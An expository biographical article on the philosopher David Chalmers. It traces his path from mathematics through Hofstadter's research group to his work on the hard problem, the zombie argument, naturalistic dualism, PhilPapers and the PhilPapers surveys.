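# David Chalmers: Career and Main Works

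## From mathematics to Hofstadter's research group, 1983–1993

David Chalmers, born in Sydney on 20 April 1966, is an Australian philosopher who works on the mind, especially consciousness, as well as on language, knowledge and artificial intelligence. He is University Professor of Philosophy and Neural Science at New York University. His best-known phrase, the "hard problem", refers to the question of why brain processes are accompanied by any experience at all. The dates below come from his *Curriculum Vitae*.

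| Years | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–1986 | University of Adelaide | BSc with honours in pure mathematics |
| 1987–1988 | University of Oxford | Postgraduate study of mathematics, on a Rhodes Scholarship |
| 1989–1993 | Indiana University | PhD, philosophy and cognitive science; research assistant, Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition |
| 1993–1995 | Washington University in St. Louis | McDonnell Fellow |
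| 1995–1998 | University of California, Santa Cruz | Assistant, associate (1997), then full professor (1998) |
| 1999–2004 | University of Arizona | Professor; director, Center for Consciousness Studies (2002–2004) |
| 2004–2017 | Australian National University | Professor; director, Centre for Consciousness (2004–2014); honorary professor since 2018 |
| 2009– | New York University | Visiting professor, professor (2012), University Professor (2015); co-director, Center for Mind, Brain, and Consciousness (since 2012) |

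Chalmers arrived in Indiana a materialist, published first on connectionism, and left with a dissertation against materialism. Connectionism is the modelling of thought with artificial neural networks, in which simple units pass signals to one another and learn by changing the strength of their connections. Materialism, or physicalism, is the view that the physical facts determine all the facts, including those about conscious experience. The consciousness that concerns Chalmers is subjective experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness. A state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when someone sees red.

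### Adelaide and Oxford

For a long time Chalmers expected to be a mathematician. He won state and national competitions and represented Australia at the Mathematical Olympiad before taking his degree at Adelaide. His CV lists only pure mathematics for the degree, while some biographies say mathematics and computer science. He remembers taking mainly mathematics, physics and computer science, which may explain the difference. In a 2016 interview with *What Is It Like to Be a Philosopher?*, he recalled taking one year of philosophy at Adelaide, getting the equivalent of a B, and then dropping the subject.

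Consciousness remained a hobby for him. He traces the interest to childhood, when songs had colours for him, and to the day when he got glasses at the age of ten and began to see the world in depth. He told the science journalist John Horgan (2015), in *How Dave Chalmers Invented the "Hard Problem"*, that he more or less understood how the brain combines information from two eyes and why that would help him catch a ball, but not why it should also make the world look so vivid. He added that he did not put it to himself that way at the time. By his last year at Adelaide he had a theory that consciousness is an "abstraction", as numbers are, and in his final presentation to the mathematics department he offered it as a solution to both the philosophy of mathematics and the philosophy of mind.

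Chalmers went to Oxford in 1987 on a Rhodes Scholarship to work with the mathematician Michael Atiyah. On the way, he hitchhiked around Europe for about four months, reading philosophical books by the roadside. Horgan places this journey after his arrival at Oxford, but Chalmers places it before, in both the interview and the short *bio* on his website. At Oxford he found the mathematics arid and filled a notebook with thoughts about consciousness instead.

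One of those thoughts came to him in late 1987, at a bookshop launch for a volume on consciousness. Chalmers reasoned that the brain mechanism that makes people talk about their consciousness must be closely connected to the basis of consciousness itself. Otherwise there could be beings that functioned and behaved like us, and so talked about experience just as we do, but had none. He concluded that such beings are impossible, or that if they are possible, nobody can solve the mind-body problem, because no argument between them and us could ever end. Zombies, imagined beings physically identical to people but without experience, would be beings of this kind.

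He took the idea to Colin McGinn, a philosopher of mind, who argued with him for an hour and was unimpressed, but told him to get some training if he was serious. Kathy Wilkes, another Oxford philosopher, gave the same advice over sherry. Chalmers assumed he would have to start again as an undergraduate, but the warden of Rhodes House suggested a graduate degree, the BPhil. This amazed Chalmers, since nothing of the kind could happen in mathematics. Michael Dummett, then director of graduate studies, encouraged him and asked for two papers.

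Chalmers wrote two papers over the Christmas break, "Intelligent Behavior and Consciousness" and "Mind, Pattern, and Information". "Intelligent Behavior and Consciousness" in effect argues that zombies are impossible, whereas Chalmers later made them famous by defending their possibility. He told *What Is It Like to Be a Philosopher?* that he was not yet clear about the different sorts of possibility, a distinction on which his later position depends.

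By the time Oxford accepted him, Chalmers had doubts about going there. Philosophy at Oxford seemed to be done mostly without science. When he mentioned consciousness to a fellow student, the student advised him to study how people use the word "conscious". Atiyah, back from a term away, urged him not to give up mathematics so quickly. Their meetings renewed Chalmers's enthusiasm, but only for about half an hour each time.

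He also sent the two papers to Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist whose *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he had read at about 13 and still ranks as the book that influenced him most. Chalmers had first read about consciousness in *The Mind's I*, a collection Hofstadter edited with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Hofstadter liked the papers and began corresponding with him. He warned Chalmers that he had seen many promising minds go "down the drain" into philosophy, then invited him to join the research group he was setting up at Indiana University.

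### The research group at Indiana

The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition occupied a large house off campus, where graduate students spent their days and often their nights. Most were computer scientists, and Chalmers says he was the only philosopher. He particularly remembers Robert French, Liane Gabora, James Marshall, Gary McGraw and Melanie Mitchell. Hofstadter was not there much, but the group held weekly meetings and workshops on subjects from humour to sexism, and Chalmers credits the group with his training in AI and cognitive science.

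Hofstadter's group wanted to know what a concept is and how people think by analogy, which its members regarded as one question. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *FARG Research Overview* puts analogy at the core of cognition. It holds that recognising a mess, whether in the back of a car or in a friend's love life, means linking the present situation to remembered ones. The group studied this in miniature worlds. Copycat, which Hofstadter and Mitchell built between 1983 and 1990, works on puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to?" The obvious rule, "replace the last letter by its successor", fails because nothing follows z, so a solver has to reinterpret the strings. In Copycat, many tiny processes, partly random and often working against each other, gradually build up a reading of the letters, and no two runs follow the same path in detail.

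Chalmers spent his first year or so enrolled in computer science. His early papers date from this period and the years just after it, and they were the main reason the philosopher Andy Clark later offered him his first job.

### Evolving a learning rule

Researchers had already used simulated evolution to set the connection strengths or layout of neural networks. In *The Evolution of Learning* (1990), Chalmers tried to evolve the learning procedure itself, starting from networks that could not learn.

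He used the simplest useful kind of network, with one layer of connections from inputs to an output. A learning rule for such a network is a formula for the change in a connection's strength, and he allowed it to depend only on what is available at that connection: its current strength w, the input signal a, the output o, and the correct answer t supplied by a teacher. The general form was

Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot).

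A 35-bit string, the "genome", set the eleven numbers k₀ to k₁₀. Each run began with 40 random genomes. To score a genome, Chalmers gave its rule to networks with random starting strengths, trained each on a different task for ten passes through the examples, and measured the share of answers they then got right, where chance was 50%. High-scoring genomes left more copies, pairs of genomes exchanged stretches of bits, and each bit had a 1% chance of flipping. He usually ran this for 1,000 generations.

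Over ten runs the best final rules scored 92.3% on average, the worst of them 79.2%. About one run in five produced a rule that engineers already knew well, the delta rule:

Δw = 4a(t − o).

The rule changes each connection in proportion to the input that passed through it and to the error, which is the difference between the right answer and the given one.

Chalmers conceded that he had chosen a formula that could express the delta rule. But the code allows some 34 billion genomes, of which roughly one in 1.5 million encodes a version of the rule. Selection found the rule much more often than blind guessing would. With 40,000 guesses, the most that one run could test, guessing would succeed less than 3% of the time.

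How well the evolved rules generalised depended on the number of tasks used to evolve them. Rules that Chalmers evolved on a single task scored 89.7% on that task and 53% on new ones, hardly better than guessing. With about ten tasks the gap nearly closed, and with twenty the rules scored 92.3% on the familiar tasks and 91.9% on new ones. A varied environment had favoured general learning, while a constant one favoured something more like an inborn skill. Chalmers compared this to the old debate over innate ideas but cautioned against relying on the comparison, because real genomes also shape the starting structure of a brain and his simulated ones had no such role. He also granted that the experiment had taught little about learning itself, since the delta rule was already well known.

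### Sentences inside a neural network

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published a major attack on connectionism. They observed that thought is compositional. The meaning of "the girl loves John" depends on its parts and their arrangement, and anyone who can think it can also think "John loves the girl". They argued that neural networks cannot achieve this unless they merely implement a classical system, which manipulates symbols according to rules.

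In *Connectionism and compositionality*, Chalmers (1993) first challenged the logic of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Everyone agreed that a network can implement a symbol system, and that such a network would handle compositional meaning. But nothing in the body of their argument exempts these networks, so if it worked, it would rule them out too. The argument therefore fails. He located the fault in their main example, a network with one unit per concept, where "the girl loves John" and "John loves the girl" are identical because they activate the same units. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern over many units, and the pattern can vary with the concept's place in the sentence.

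Fodor and Brian McLaughlin further objected that even if a network could store structure in this distributed form, it could not use that structure, because processing that respects structure needs the parts to be explicitly present. Chalmers had tested this in a 1990 experiment. He encoded 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their passive counterparts using a network design by the computer scientist Jordan Pollack. The network receives three items of 13 units each, compresses them into a middle layer of 13 units and learns to reproduce all three as output. The middle layer must then hold a compact code for the whole, which the network can take in again as one item of a larger structure.

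A second network learned to turn the code of an active sentence into the code of its passive without taking the sentence apart. Chalmers trained it on 75 pairs and tested it on the other 50. All 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive sentence, and the reverse direction worked equally well.

That is a clear counterexample, within narrow limits, to the claim that it cannot be done. The sentences all followed one pattern, with five possible words for each slot, and the encoding network had been trained on all 250 of them, so only the second step was tested on new input. A later paper, *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation*, cites Chalmers's remark that the encoder generalised poorly when he trained it on a random sample. The paper attributes this mainly to the way he had coded the words, and reports perfect generalisation with a different coding.

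Fodor and McLaughlin's better argument was that connectionists had to explain why minds *must* be systematic, and a network that is systematic when wired one way and unsystematic when wired another does not show why. Chalmers answered that a brain wired differently might not be systematic either, and that what matters is whether it would still be systematic after a different upbringing. He admitted that connectionists had no account of development to settle this, so the demand for an explanation still stands.

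Chalmers thanks Hofstadter in the acknowledgements, and Hofstadter's influence shows elsewhere in these pages too. According to Chalmers, connectionists are most deeply committed to rejecting the idea that a single indivisible symbol can carry meaning. The members of Hofstadter's group rejected much the same picture of thought, although their programs were not neural networks.

### The quarrel over analogy

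Chalmers and Hofstadter wrote one paper together, *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992), with Robert French. They criticized AI researchers for giving a program a tidy description of a situation and then crediting it with insight. One target was BACON, a program that "rediscovered" scientific laws, including one of Kepler's, from data its programmers had already selected, whereas Kepler had to work out which figures mattered.

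Another was the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), which takes two descriptions, such as those of the solar system and the atom, and finds the best match between the relations in each. The three authors argued that if the programmers have already written both descriptions so that they correspond, the program's success is "somewhat hollow", a phrase that *Spontaneous Analogy by Piggybacking on a Perceptual System* quotes with approval. They also claimed that perception cannot be separated from the rest of thought even in principle, so no separate "representation module" could supply the descriptions. They offered Copycat as the better model because it builds its reading of the letters while it looks for the match.

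Hofstadter reprinted the paper in his book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, and Burns (1995), in a review with the same title, listed it among three chapters for readers who want a quick tour. SME's builders, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), objected in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* that SME's inputs usually contain irrelevant and misleading material, that some are far larger than anything Copycat handles, and that programs built for other purposes often write these inputs.

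Their best evidence is a program called PHINEAS. Given the example of a hot brick in cold water, and no theory of heat, it searches its memory for similar behaviour and finds liquid flowing until two pressures are equal. It uses SME to match pressure with temperature and proposes a new process that amounts to heat flow, then goes back to fill in the details. The program alternates between building descriptions and matching them, but uses a separate module for each.

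Forbus and colleagues have the better case on the claim of principle, since a working system that keeps the two apart is hard to reconcile with "cannot be separated". The complaint about method holds up better, because they acknowledge that people still wrote some of SME's inputs by hand. A milder form of this complaint applies to Copycat, which also starts from a sparse description that someone has supplied.

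### The turn to philosophy

Several people advised Chalmers to specialise in AI, which was then a popular topic, while consciousness received very little attention outside philosophy. He decided that he could work on consciousness the way he wanted only in philosophy, and changed programmes. He has never taken a full course in the philosophy of mind. He taught himself by reading everything he could find and keeping a categorised bibliography, which later grew into the PhilPapers database.

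The reading led Chalmers to give up materialism. He came to think that it was incompatible with things he already believed, and that he would have to be some sort of dualist, or perhaps a panpsychist, someone who holds that experience is present throughout nature. Gregg Rosenberg, a fellow student with whom he had many conversations, nudged him towards panpsychism. Chalmers then spent most of a year unable to write. One evening in October 1992 he started writing, and by morning he had an extended outline. He finished the dissertation, *Toward a Theory of Consciousness*, in April 1993.

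Hofstadter was Chalmers's main adviser, but they did not work closely on the dissertation. Hofstadter gave him some useful comments but found it "a bit foreign", partly because of the philosophical jargon and partly because it concluded that experience does not reduce to physical processes. Hofstadter was only an adjunct in the philosophy department, so Chalmers also needed a philosopher, and the logician J. Michael Dunn became co-adviser. The other committee members were Tim van Gelder, who worked on the philosophy of connectionism, and the psychologist Robert Goldstone. The committee was a bit bemused and gave Chalmers a hard time at the defence.

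Chalmers did not persuade Hofstadter, his former adviser. He told *What Is It Like to Be a Philosopher?* that Hofstadter says so in *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), a book on consciousness and the self. The book has chapters on zombies and on the knowledge argument, which concerns whether someone who knew every physical fact about colour would still learn something on first seeing it.

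## The hard problem and The Conscious Mind, 1993–1998

By 1993 Chalmers had published mostly on AI and cognitive science, and to many philosophy departments he did not look much like a philosopher. His first job search led to three interviews and one campus visit, to the University of Chicago. By his own account, he botched the visit by presenting his writing sample when the department wanted something else. Andy Clark, who was moving to Washington University in St. Louis to set up a programme in philosophy, neuroscience and psychology, offered him a two-year fellowship there, funded by the James S. McDonnell Foundation.

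In St. Louis Chalmers turned the dissertation into a book. He taught a graduate seminar from it in his first year and, as he told WashU's *Q&A*, gave it "a good going-over" with the students. The book kept the dissertation's structure and added three chapters at the end. Oxford University Press found the title *Toward a Theory of Consciousness* too boring, so the book became *The Conscious Mind: In Search of a Fundamental Theory*. Chalmers's favourite unused title was "Songs of Supervenience and Experience". In St. Louis he and Clark also began work on the extended mind, the thesis that tools outside the body can be parts of a person's mind.

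### The Tucson talk

During his first year in St. Louis, Chalmers saw an advertisement for an interdisciplinary conference, "Toward a Scientific Basis of Consciousness", in Tucson, Arizona, in April 1994. He sent in an abstract and expected to present a poster. One of the organisers, Stuart Hameroff, liked the abstract enough to put him in the opening session, after the established philosophers Owen Flanagan and Alvin Goldman. In the first few minutes of his talk, Chalmers separated the "easy problems" of consciousness from the "hard problem", then sketched his own view. The audience cared much more about the distinction than about his view, and later speakers kept returning to it.

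This surprised him, because he thought he was saying something "both well-known and obvious", as he told What Is It Like to Be a Philosopher? The philosopher Thomas Nagel had made the point in a 1974 essay on what it is like to be a bat. The philosopher Joseph Levine had been writing about an "explanatory gap" since 1983. Even the neuroscientist Christof Koch had told a magazine in 1992 that he wanted to set aside "the really difficult aspects, like subjective feelings".

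The label succeeded largely because of its timing. Koch and Francis Crick, Dennett, and the physicist Roger Penrose had all recently published on consciousness, and many people did not know what to make of the revival. The Tucson conference brought several disciplines together, and the phrase gave them a common name for what they disagreed about. People could use it without accepting dualism; a neuroscientist, for example, could say "hard problem" to identify what she was not working on.

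Horgan covered the conference for *Scientific American*. Chalmers disliked the article, which portrayed him as claiming that philosophy could solve what science could not, and Horgan told him to write his own. Chalmers's article came out in December 1995, and he thinks it is probably his most widely read work.

### Seeing red: the easy problems and the hard one

Chalmers set out the hard problem for academic readers in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), which distinguishes it from the easy problems. When a driver sees a red traffic light, the visual system distinguishes it from green, and the driver attends to it, brakes, and can say afterwards that it was red. Each of these is a function of the driver's brain, and scientists explain a function by finding the mechanism that performs it. Chalmers counts discrimination, attention, verbal report, the control of behaviour and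 the difference between sleep and waking among the easy problems. He meant "easy" in a relative sense, since he expected the details to take a century or two to work out.

The driver also has an experience of vivid red. The hard problem is to explain why all this processing comes with any experience, when it might have gone on "in the dark". Chalmers argues that a complete account of the functions leaves this question open, and he uses genes as a contrast. Someone who accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene". Chalmers sees no such misunderstanding in a person who accepts a full account of how the brain discriminates and reports red and still asks why it feels like something.

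He applied this test to existing theories. Crick and Koch had proposed that brain oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness, perhaps because they bind information about, for example, an object's colour and shape. Chalmers replied that this would explain binding but not why binding comes with experience. He raised the same objection to the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory that the contents of consciousness are those that a "global workspace" broadcasts to the rest of the brain. He argued that this explains why the contents are widely available but not why anyone experiences them.

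One objection is that vitalists also thought no physical mechanism could account for life, and they were wrong. The philosophers Patricia and Paul Churchland made a similar objection, and Paul Churchland imagined someone two centuries ago arguing that physics could never explain light. Chalmers answers that vitalists doubted whether physical mechanisms could perform functions such as reproduction and growth, and that this doubt disappeared once biologists found the mechanisms. Someone can doubt that physical mechanisms explain experience without doubting that the brain can perform its functions. This is a good answer for anyone who agrees that experience is more than a set of functions, but Dennett does not agree, so for him the comparison with life still holds.

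### Santa Cruz and the reception of the book

Chalmers went back on the job market in December 1994, this time with a letter from David Lewis, a leading materialist who had read his dissertation and liked it. He chose the University of California, Santa Cruz, over Johns Hopkins and Rice, which had better-known departments, partly because he wanted to live near the ocean after seven years in the Midwest. He started as an assistant professor in 1995 and was a full professor by 1998. The department had no graduate programme, so he taught undergraduates, in courses including ones on paradoxes and the meaning of life. He also suffered from writer's block, and says he wrote only two reply pieces in three and a half years there. One of them, *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers 1997), answers 26 commentaries on his 1995 paper.

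*The Conscious Mind* appeared in April 1996, around the time that the chess champion Garry Kasparov was playing the computer Deep Blue. *Time* ran a cover story on machine consciousness that gave the book a central role. Chalmers's CV lists more than thirty reviews, including ones in *Nature*, *The Economist* and *First Things*. He felt that some early reviewers were responding more to the publicity than to the book. Lewis, whose views the book attacks, called it "exceptionally ambitious and exceptionally successful". Raymond Tallis (2011) praised its clarity and its attention to opposing views, but found the arguments "sometimes wearyingly" long.

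### The zombie argument

The hard problem concerns explanation, and a materialist can admit that the explanation is missing. In the book Chalmers argues for something stronger, that materialism is false. The best-known of his arguments runs as follows:

1. Zombies are conceivable. There is no contradiction in the idea of a world physically identical to ours, particle for particle, in which nobody has any experience.
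2. Whatever is ideally conceivable is possible. "Ideally" means that the idea would survive perfect reasoning. A false theorem may seem conceivable to a tired student, but not to a perfect mathematician.
3. If zombies are possible, materialism is false. In the zombie world the same physical facts hold without the facts about experience, so the physical facts do not fix everything.

Chalmers thinks the laws of nature rule out zombies, just as they rule out a stone that falls upwards. His argument requires only that a world with zombies involve no contradiction.

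Dennett rejects premise 1 because he thinks that people who claim to conceive of a zombie have not imagined it in enough detail. In his view, they imagine a body that walks and talks and declare it unconscious, but leave out the layers of self-monitoring, memory and reaction that a physical duplicate would have. Dennett holds that once all of these are included, there is no separate experience left to remove. Chalmers regards this as avoiding the question, since experience is what a theory of consciousness has to explain. Neither can prove the other wrong. Nobody has derived a contradiction from the zombie description, but this is weak evidence that the description is consistent, because it covers an entire brain and a contradiction would be easy to miss.

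Robert Kirk, a philosopher who had once defended zombies, tried to show that they involve a contradiction. If zombies are possible, he argued, then a person is a zombie plus some experiences. The zombie part cannot detect the experiences, and the experiences cannot detect anything, so the whole person cannot detect them either, which is absurd. Chalmers replies on his website that the last step is invalid, because if a brain were cut into two jagged halves, neither half may know what the whole brain knew.

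### Why "water is H₂O" matters

Many materialists accept premise 1 and reject premise 2, citing the example of water and H₂O. Nobody could work out water's chemical formula just by thinking about the word "water", so it seems conceivable that water is not H₂O. Yet most philosophers, following Saul Kripke, hold that water could not have been anything else. If so, some conceivable things are impossible, and zombies may be among them.

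Chalmers answers that the word "water" has two aspects of meaning, which he calls its primary and secondary intensions. The two differ in an imaginary world where the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. If we suppose that this world is the actual one, and that chemists have tested our own lakes and found XYZ, then "water" refers to XYZ. If we instead keep the assumption that our lakes contain H₂O and treat the XYZ world as a mere alternative, then its lakes contain something that looks like water but is not water.

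| | Our world, with H₂O in the lakes | A world with XYZ in the lakes |
|---|---|---|
| Primary intension of "water" (world considered as actual) | H₂O | XYZ |
| Secondary intension of "water" (world considered as a mere alternative) | H₂O | H₂O, if there is any |

So "water is H₂O" is necessary on the secondary intension but not on the primary one. Someone who conceives that water is not H₂O has thought of a possible world, the one with XYZ in the lakes, but described it misleadingly. The example therefore does not show that a whole world can be conceivable yet impossible, as the materialist needs it to.

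Polcyn (2011), in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism and Its Semantic Premise*, sets out the resulting argument. P is the complete microphysical truth about the universe, and Q is a truth about experience, such as that someone is seeing blue. "P and not Q" is conceivable, so it is true in some possible world on the primary intensions of P and Q. If their primary and secondary intensions are the same, it is also true in that world on the secondary intensions, and materialism is false.

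For Q the two intensions are plausibly the same, because anything that feels like pain is pain, whereas something can look like water without being water. Chalmers suggested in the book that the physical terms in P also have matching intensions, but he later changed his mind. A word like "mass" may pick out whatever plays a certain role in physics, while the thing that plays this role in our world has an inner nature that physics does not describe. The zombie world might then share our physics but not that inner nature, which might be what gives rise to experience. Chalmers calls this option panprotopsychism, and says that he is sympathetic to it and has never had an argument against it. The amended argument shows at most that either materialism is false or matter has an inner nature with a special connection to experience.

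Materialists can also say that the link between brain and experience is necessary in a way that the water example does not illustrate, so that the zombie world is conceivable under any description and still impossible. Chalmers calls such a link a "strong necessity" and sees no reason to believe that any exist. The philosopher Christopher Hill replied that zombies seem possible only because people have two separate ways of knowing about their own states, through science and through introspection, and that this proves nothing about what is possible. Chalmers agrees that the real dispute is whether there are fewer possible worlds than conceivable ones. He has explained away the standard counterexample to premise 2, but that does not prove the premise. In his 2019 paper *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'*, David Papineau still described the materialism that rejects the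 premise as "orthodox".

Katalin Balog objected that a zombie philosopher would reason exactly as Chalmers does, even though materialism is true in the zombie world. If the zombie's premises are also true, the reasoning must be faulty. Chalmers denies that the zombie's premises are true. He imagines a debate in that world where Zombie Chalmers insists that experience exists and Zombie Dennett denies it, and he says Zombie Dennett is surely right.

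### The exchange with Searle

John Searle, the Berkeley philosopher known for arguing that running a program is not enough for understanding, agrees with Chalmers that consciousness is irreducible. But he attacked *The Conscious Mind* in "Consciousness & the Philosophers" (1997), published in the *New York Review of Books*. One of his objections was that if we may imagine different laws of nature, we can also imagine a world like ours in which pigs fly, and this does not make flying nonphysical.

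Chalmers (1997) answered in a letter to the same paper that a world with flying pigs is not physically identical to ours, because it has extra matter hovering above the ground. The position of every pig follows from the position of every particle. Searle replied alongside the letter that if consciousness is a physical feature of brains, removing it is a physical change too, and that Chalmers had assumed what he set out to prove.

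In a further response on his website, Chalmers said that he holds fixed only the facts and laws of microphysics and stipulates nothing about consciousness or pigs. Those facts and laws entail the facts about pigs but not the facts about experience. Chalmers has the stronger argument on this point, because Searle had granted that one can imagine the physical world without consciousness and never showed how to derive consciousness from microphysics alone.

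Chalmers and Searle also disagreed about whether functional organisation, the pattern of causal relations among a system's parts, determines what the system experiences. Searle cited patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, who can be completely paralysed but conscious. He argued that because these patients behave like unconscious people, they have the same functional organisation but a different consciousness. But Chalmers's definition includes what happens inside the head, where a great deal happens in these patients that does not happen in an unconscious person.

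### Does experience do anything?

Another of Searle's objections was stronger. He wrote that he drinks because he is thirsty and says "I am in pain" because he is in pain, and that any philosopher whose conclusions conflict with this should recheck the premises. Chalmers had raised the problem himself in the book. Every physical event seems to have a sufficient physical explanation, which leaves nothing for a nonphysical experience to cause. The view that experience has no effects is called epiphenomenalism.

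Chalmers accepts part of the charge. He says that experience is "explanatorily superfluous", a phrase he came to prefer to the book's "explanatorily irrelevant". People do drink because they are thirsty, but an explanation of the drinking can succeed without mentioning that the thirst feels like something. He is neutral on whether experience *causes* anything. It might, for example, if it is the inner nature of the states that physics describes only from outside. He thinks experience would be no less superfluous under ordinary interactionism, on which a nonphysical mind acts on neurons, because one could describe all of that action without mentioning that it feels like anything.

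The case of pain is harder, because a zombie twin would also say "I am in pain" as a result of the same brain processes. This puzzle had struck Chalmers at the Oxford bookshop in 1987, when he took it to show that zombies are impossible. In the book he accepts the puzzle and argues that it is odd but does not refute his view. If people knew about their experiences only because the experiences reliably caused their beliefs, he reasons, they could doubt whether the causal link was working, but nobody can seriously doubt being conscious. He concludes that they know about their experiences more directly, through what he calls acquaintance, and that the experiences themselves are evidence that zombies lack.

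That may protect the knowledge, but it gives less protection to what we say about pain. The same brain processes would have produced the same sentences even if there had been no pain, so their truth begins to look like luck. Chalmers admits that this is counterintuitive but says that sound arguments force him to accept it.

### Naturalistic dualism

Chalmers calls his own position naturalistic dualism. It is dualist because it holds that experience does not reduce to anything physical, and naturalistic because it holds that experience depends on the physical by laws of nature. He compares his approach to nineteenth-century physics. When physicists could not explain electromagnetism mechanically, James Clerk Maxwell and others treated charge and electromagnetic forces as basic and looked for the laws governing them. Chalmers wants to treat experience as basic too, and to look for "psychophysical"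 laws that connect particular physical processes with particular experiences. These laws would leave physics unchanged, and they would not explain why experience exists at all, just as physics does not explain why matter exists.

Noa Latham objected that this would take an enormous number of new laws, at least one for every basic sensory quality. Chalmers answered that one simple mapping can connect two very complicated spaces, as often happens in mathematics. He has not found the mapping, but he proposed some constraints on it. The structure of experience should match the structure of the information that the brain makes available for report and control. Systems with the same functional organisation should also have the same experiences. He supported this second constraint with his "fading qualia" argument, about replacing neurons with chips. More speculatively, he suggested that information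 has two aspects, one physical and one experiential.

The last idea leads towards panpsychism, because information is everywhere. If all information has an experiential side, then even a thermostat has some very simple experience, and the book contains several pages on what that might be like. Searle quoted them with disbelief, called panpsychism absurd, and insisted that Chalmers was committed to it. The text supports Chalmers on the question of commitment. He applied the principle to "at least some" information, explored both a restricted and an unrestricted version, and wrote that the two-aspect theory was more likely wrong than right. He was agnostic about panpsychism, though he clearly liked it more than most philosophers and thought that nobody had a compelling argument against it.

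Chalmers has since found faults in the book, though he has not withdrawn its main argument. The clearest fault is in the chapter on quantum mechanics, where he defended the view that the universe is always in a superposition, a combination of many states at once, and tried to show why each observer nevertheless experiences a single definite world. His proof assumed that isolating part of a superposition and then letting it develop gives the same result as letting the whole develop and then isolating the part, which is not true in general. "I have to eat some crow on this one," he wrote, and he hoped that a narrower version could be repaired. In 2016 he said he would change any number of things, since he had written most of the book "after only four years or so of doing philosophy".

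## Arizona and Canberra: research centres, PhilPapers and wider philosophy

By 1998 Chalmers had a widely discussed book and a full professorship, but no graduate students. In an interview with What Is It Like to Be a Philosopher?, he said this added to a "faint sense of unreality" about Santa Cruz. The philosophy department at the University of Arizona, which had a strong doctoral programme, offered him a job, and he moved to Tucson in 1999.

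The university had just started a Center for Consciousness Studies, which Chalmers had helped to get funded. His CV lists a $1.5 million grant in 1999 from the Fetzer Institute, a private foundation. He was the center's associate director at first and its director from 2002, and he thinks it was the first center of its kind. He also spent three years as director of graduate studies, and he says that looking after students made him a less self-involved philosopher.

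### Conferences and a society

Chalmers joined the organisers of the Tucson conferences after his 1994 talk there. He served on the programme committee in 1996 and had a role in every biennial meeting up to 2014, chairing or co-chairing the programme in 2000, 2002, 2004, 2012 and 2014. His CV lists no Tucson role after 2014, the year he settled in New York.

In the short bio on his website, Chalmers says he is proud of having co-founded the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness. He chaired its board from 1997 to 2003, helped to steer its early conferences, and was its president in 2014. By the end of the 1990s, consciousness researchers had a society, regular conferences and a research center, all of which he had helped to set up or run.

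### The return to Australia

Chalmers had always hoped to go back to Australia, where his family lived. The Australian government was offering large fellowships to attract successful Australians home, and the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra asked whether he would apply for one. His Federation Fellowship, worth $1.3 million, ran from 2004 to 2009. It allowed him to set up a Centre for Consciousness, which he directed until 2014.

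He also liked the way philosophers worked in Canberra. He had long sympathised with the "Canberra Plan", a method associated with Frank Jackson and other ANU philosophers. Its followers collect what people ordinarily assume about something, such as colour or pain, and look for whatever in the scientific picture of the world best fits those assumptions. The department met for tea every afternoon and held several talks a week. Chalmers organised many conferences, some of them at the university's beachside campus at Kioloa, on subjects that included the vegetative state and whether questions about what exists have definite answers. He got more writing done at ANU than anywhere else, partly, he says, because he had one office for writing and another for the internet.

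As the fellowship was ending, several American universities approached him. He began spending one semester a year at New York University in autumn 2009 and took a permanent post there in 2012. He moved full time in 2014, after ten years in Canberra, which had come to feel "almost too comfortable".

### From a reading list to PhilPapers

The bibliography that Chalmers had compiled at Indiana to teach himself the philosophy of mind kept growing. He shared it with friends and later put it online. In late 2004 David Bourget, a graduate student in Toronto whom Chalmers did not know, emailed to say he had written software that added new features to it. Bourget was a philosopher of consciousness as well as a good engineer, and he soon moved to ANU to write his doctorate with Chalmers.

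Bourget and Chalmers released the improved bibliography as MindPapers in about 2007. They then realised that the same software could cover all of philosophy, and launched PhilPapers at the start of 2009. On launch day, a dean at ANU took the site offline after a publisher accused it of stealing material. Chalmers was at a Leonard Cohen concert and spent most of it on his phone dealing with the problem. He and Bourget explained that the site only linked to the publisher's own pages, and it was back within hours. The publisher later became a supporter after noticing that PhilPapers sent it readers.

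PhilPapers began as a list of work available online and became a general index of philosophy, with more than two million entries according to Chalmers's CV. University libraries fund it through subscriptions, and volunteers edit its categories. By 2016 there were more than 600 of these editors. Chalmers credits Bourget with "the work that really matters". Chalmers himself has worked mostly on the category system, which he attributes to a "geeky passion for taxonomy".

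### What philosophers believe

Bourget and Chalmers also used PhilPapers to survey philosophers' views. PhilPapers reports that 3,226 people took the first survey, in November 2009, including 1,803 who taught philosophy or had a PhD. For their main analysis, Bourget and Chalmers used the answers of 931 philosophers from 99 leading departments.

The most recent survey dates from October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world who publish in English, and 1,785 of them, or 23%, completed it. Everyone answered 40 main questions and at least ten of a further 60. Several questions touch on Chalmers's own work:

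| Question in the 2020 survey | Share who accepted or leaned towards each answer |
|---|---|
| Mind | Physicalism 52%, non-physicalism 32% |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | Yes 62%, no 30% |
| Zombies | Inconceivable 16%, conceivable but not possible 37%, possible 24% |
| Extended mind | Yes 51%, no 37% |
| Is there a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not rest on observation)? | Yes 73%, no 18% |

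Most of the philosophers surveyed accept that there is a hard problem, but only about a third reject physicalism, so many must accept the problem without drawing Chalmers's conclusion from it. The most common answer about zombies contradicts the second premise of his argument, that whatever is ideally conceivable is possible.

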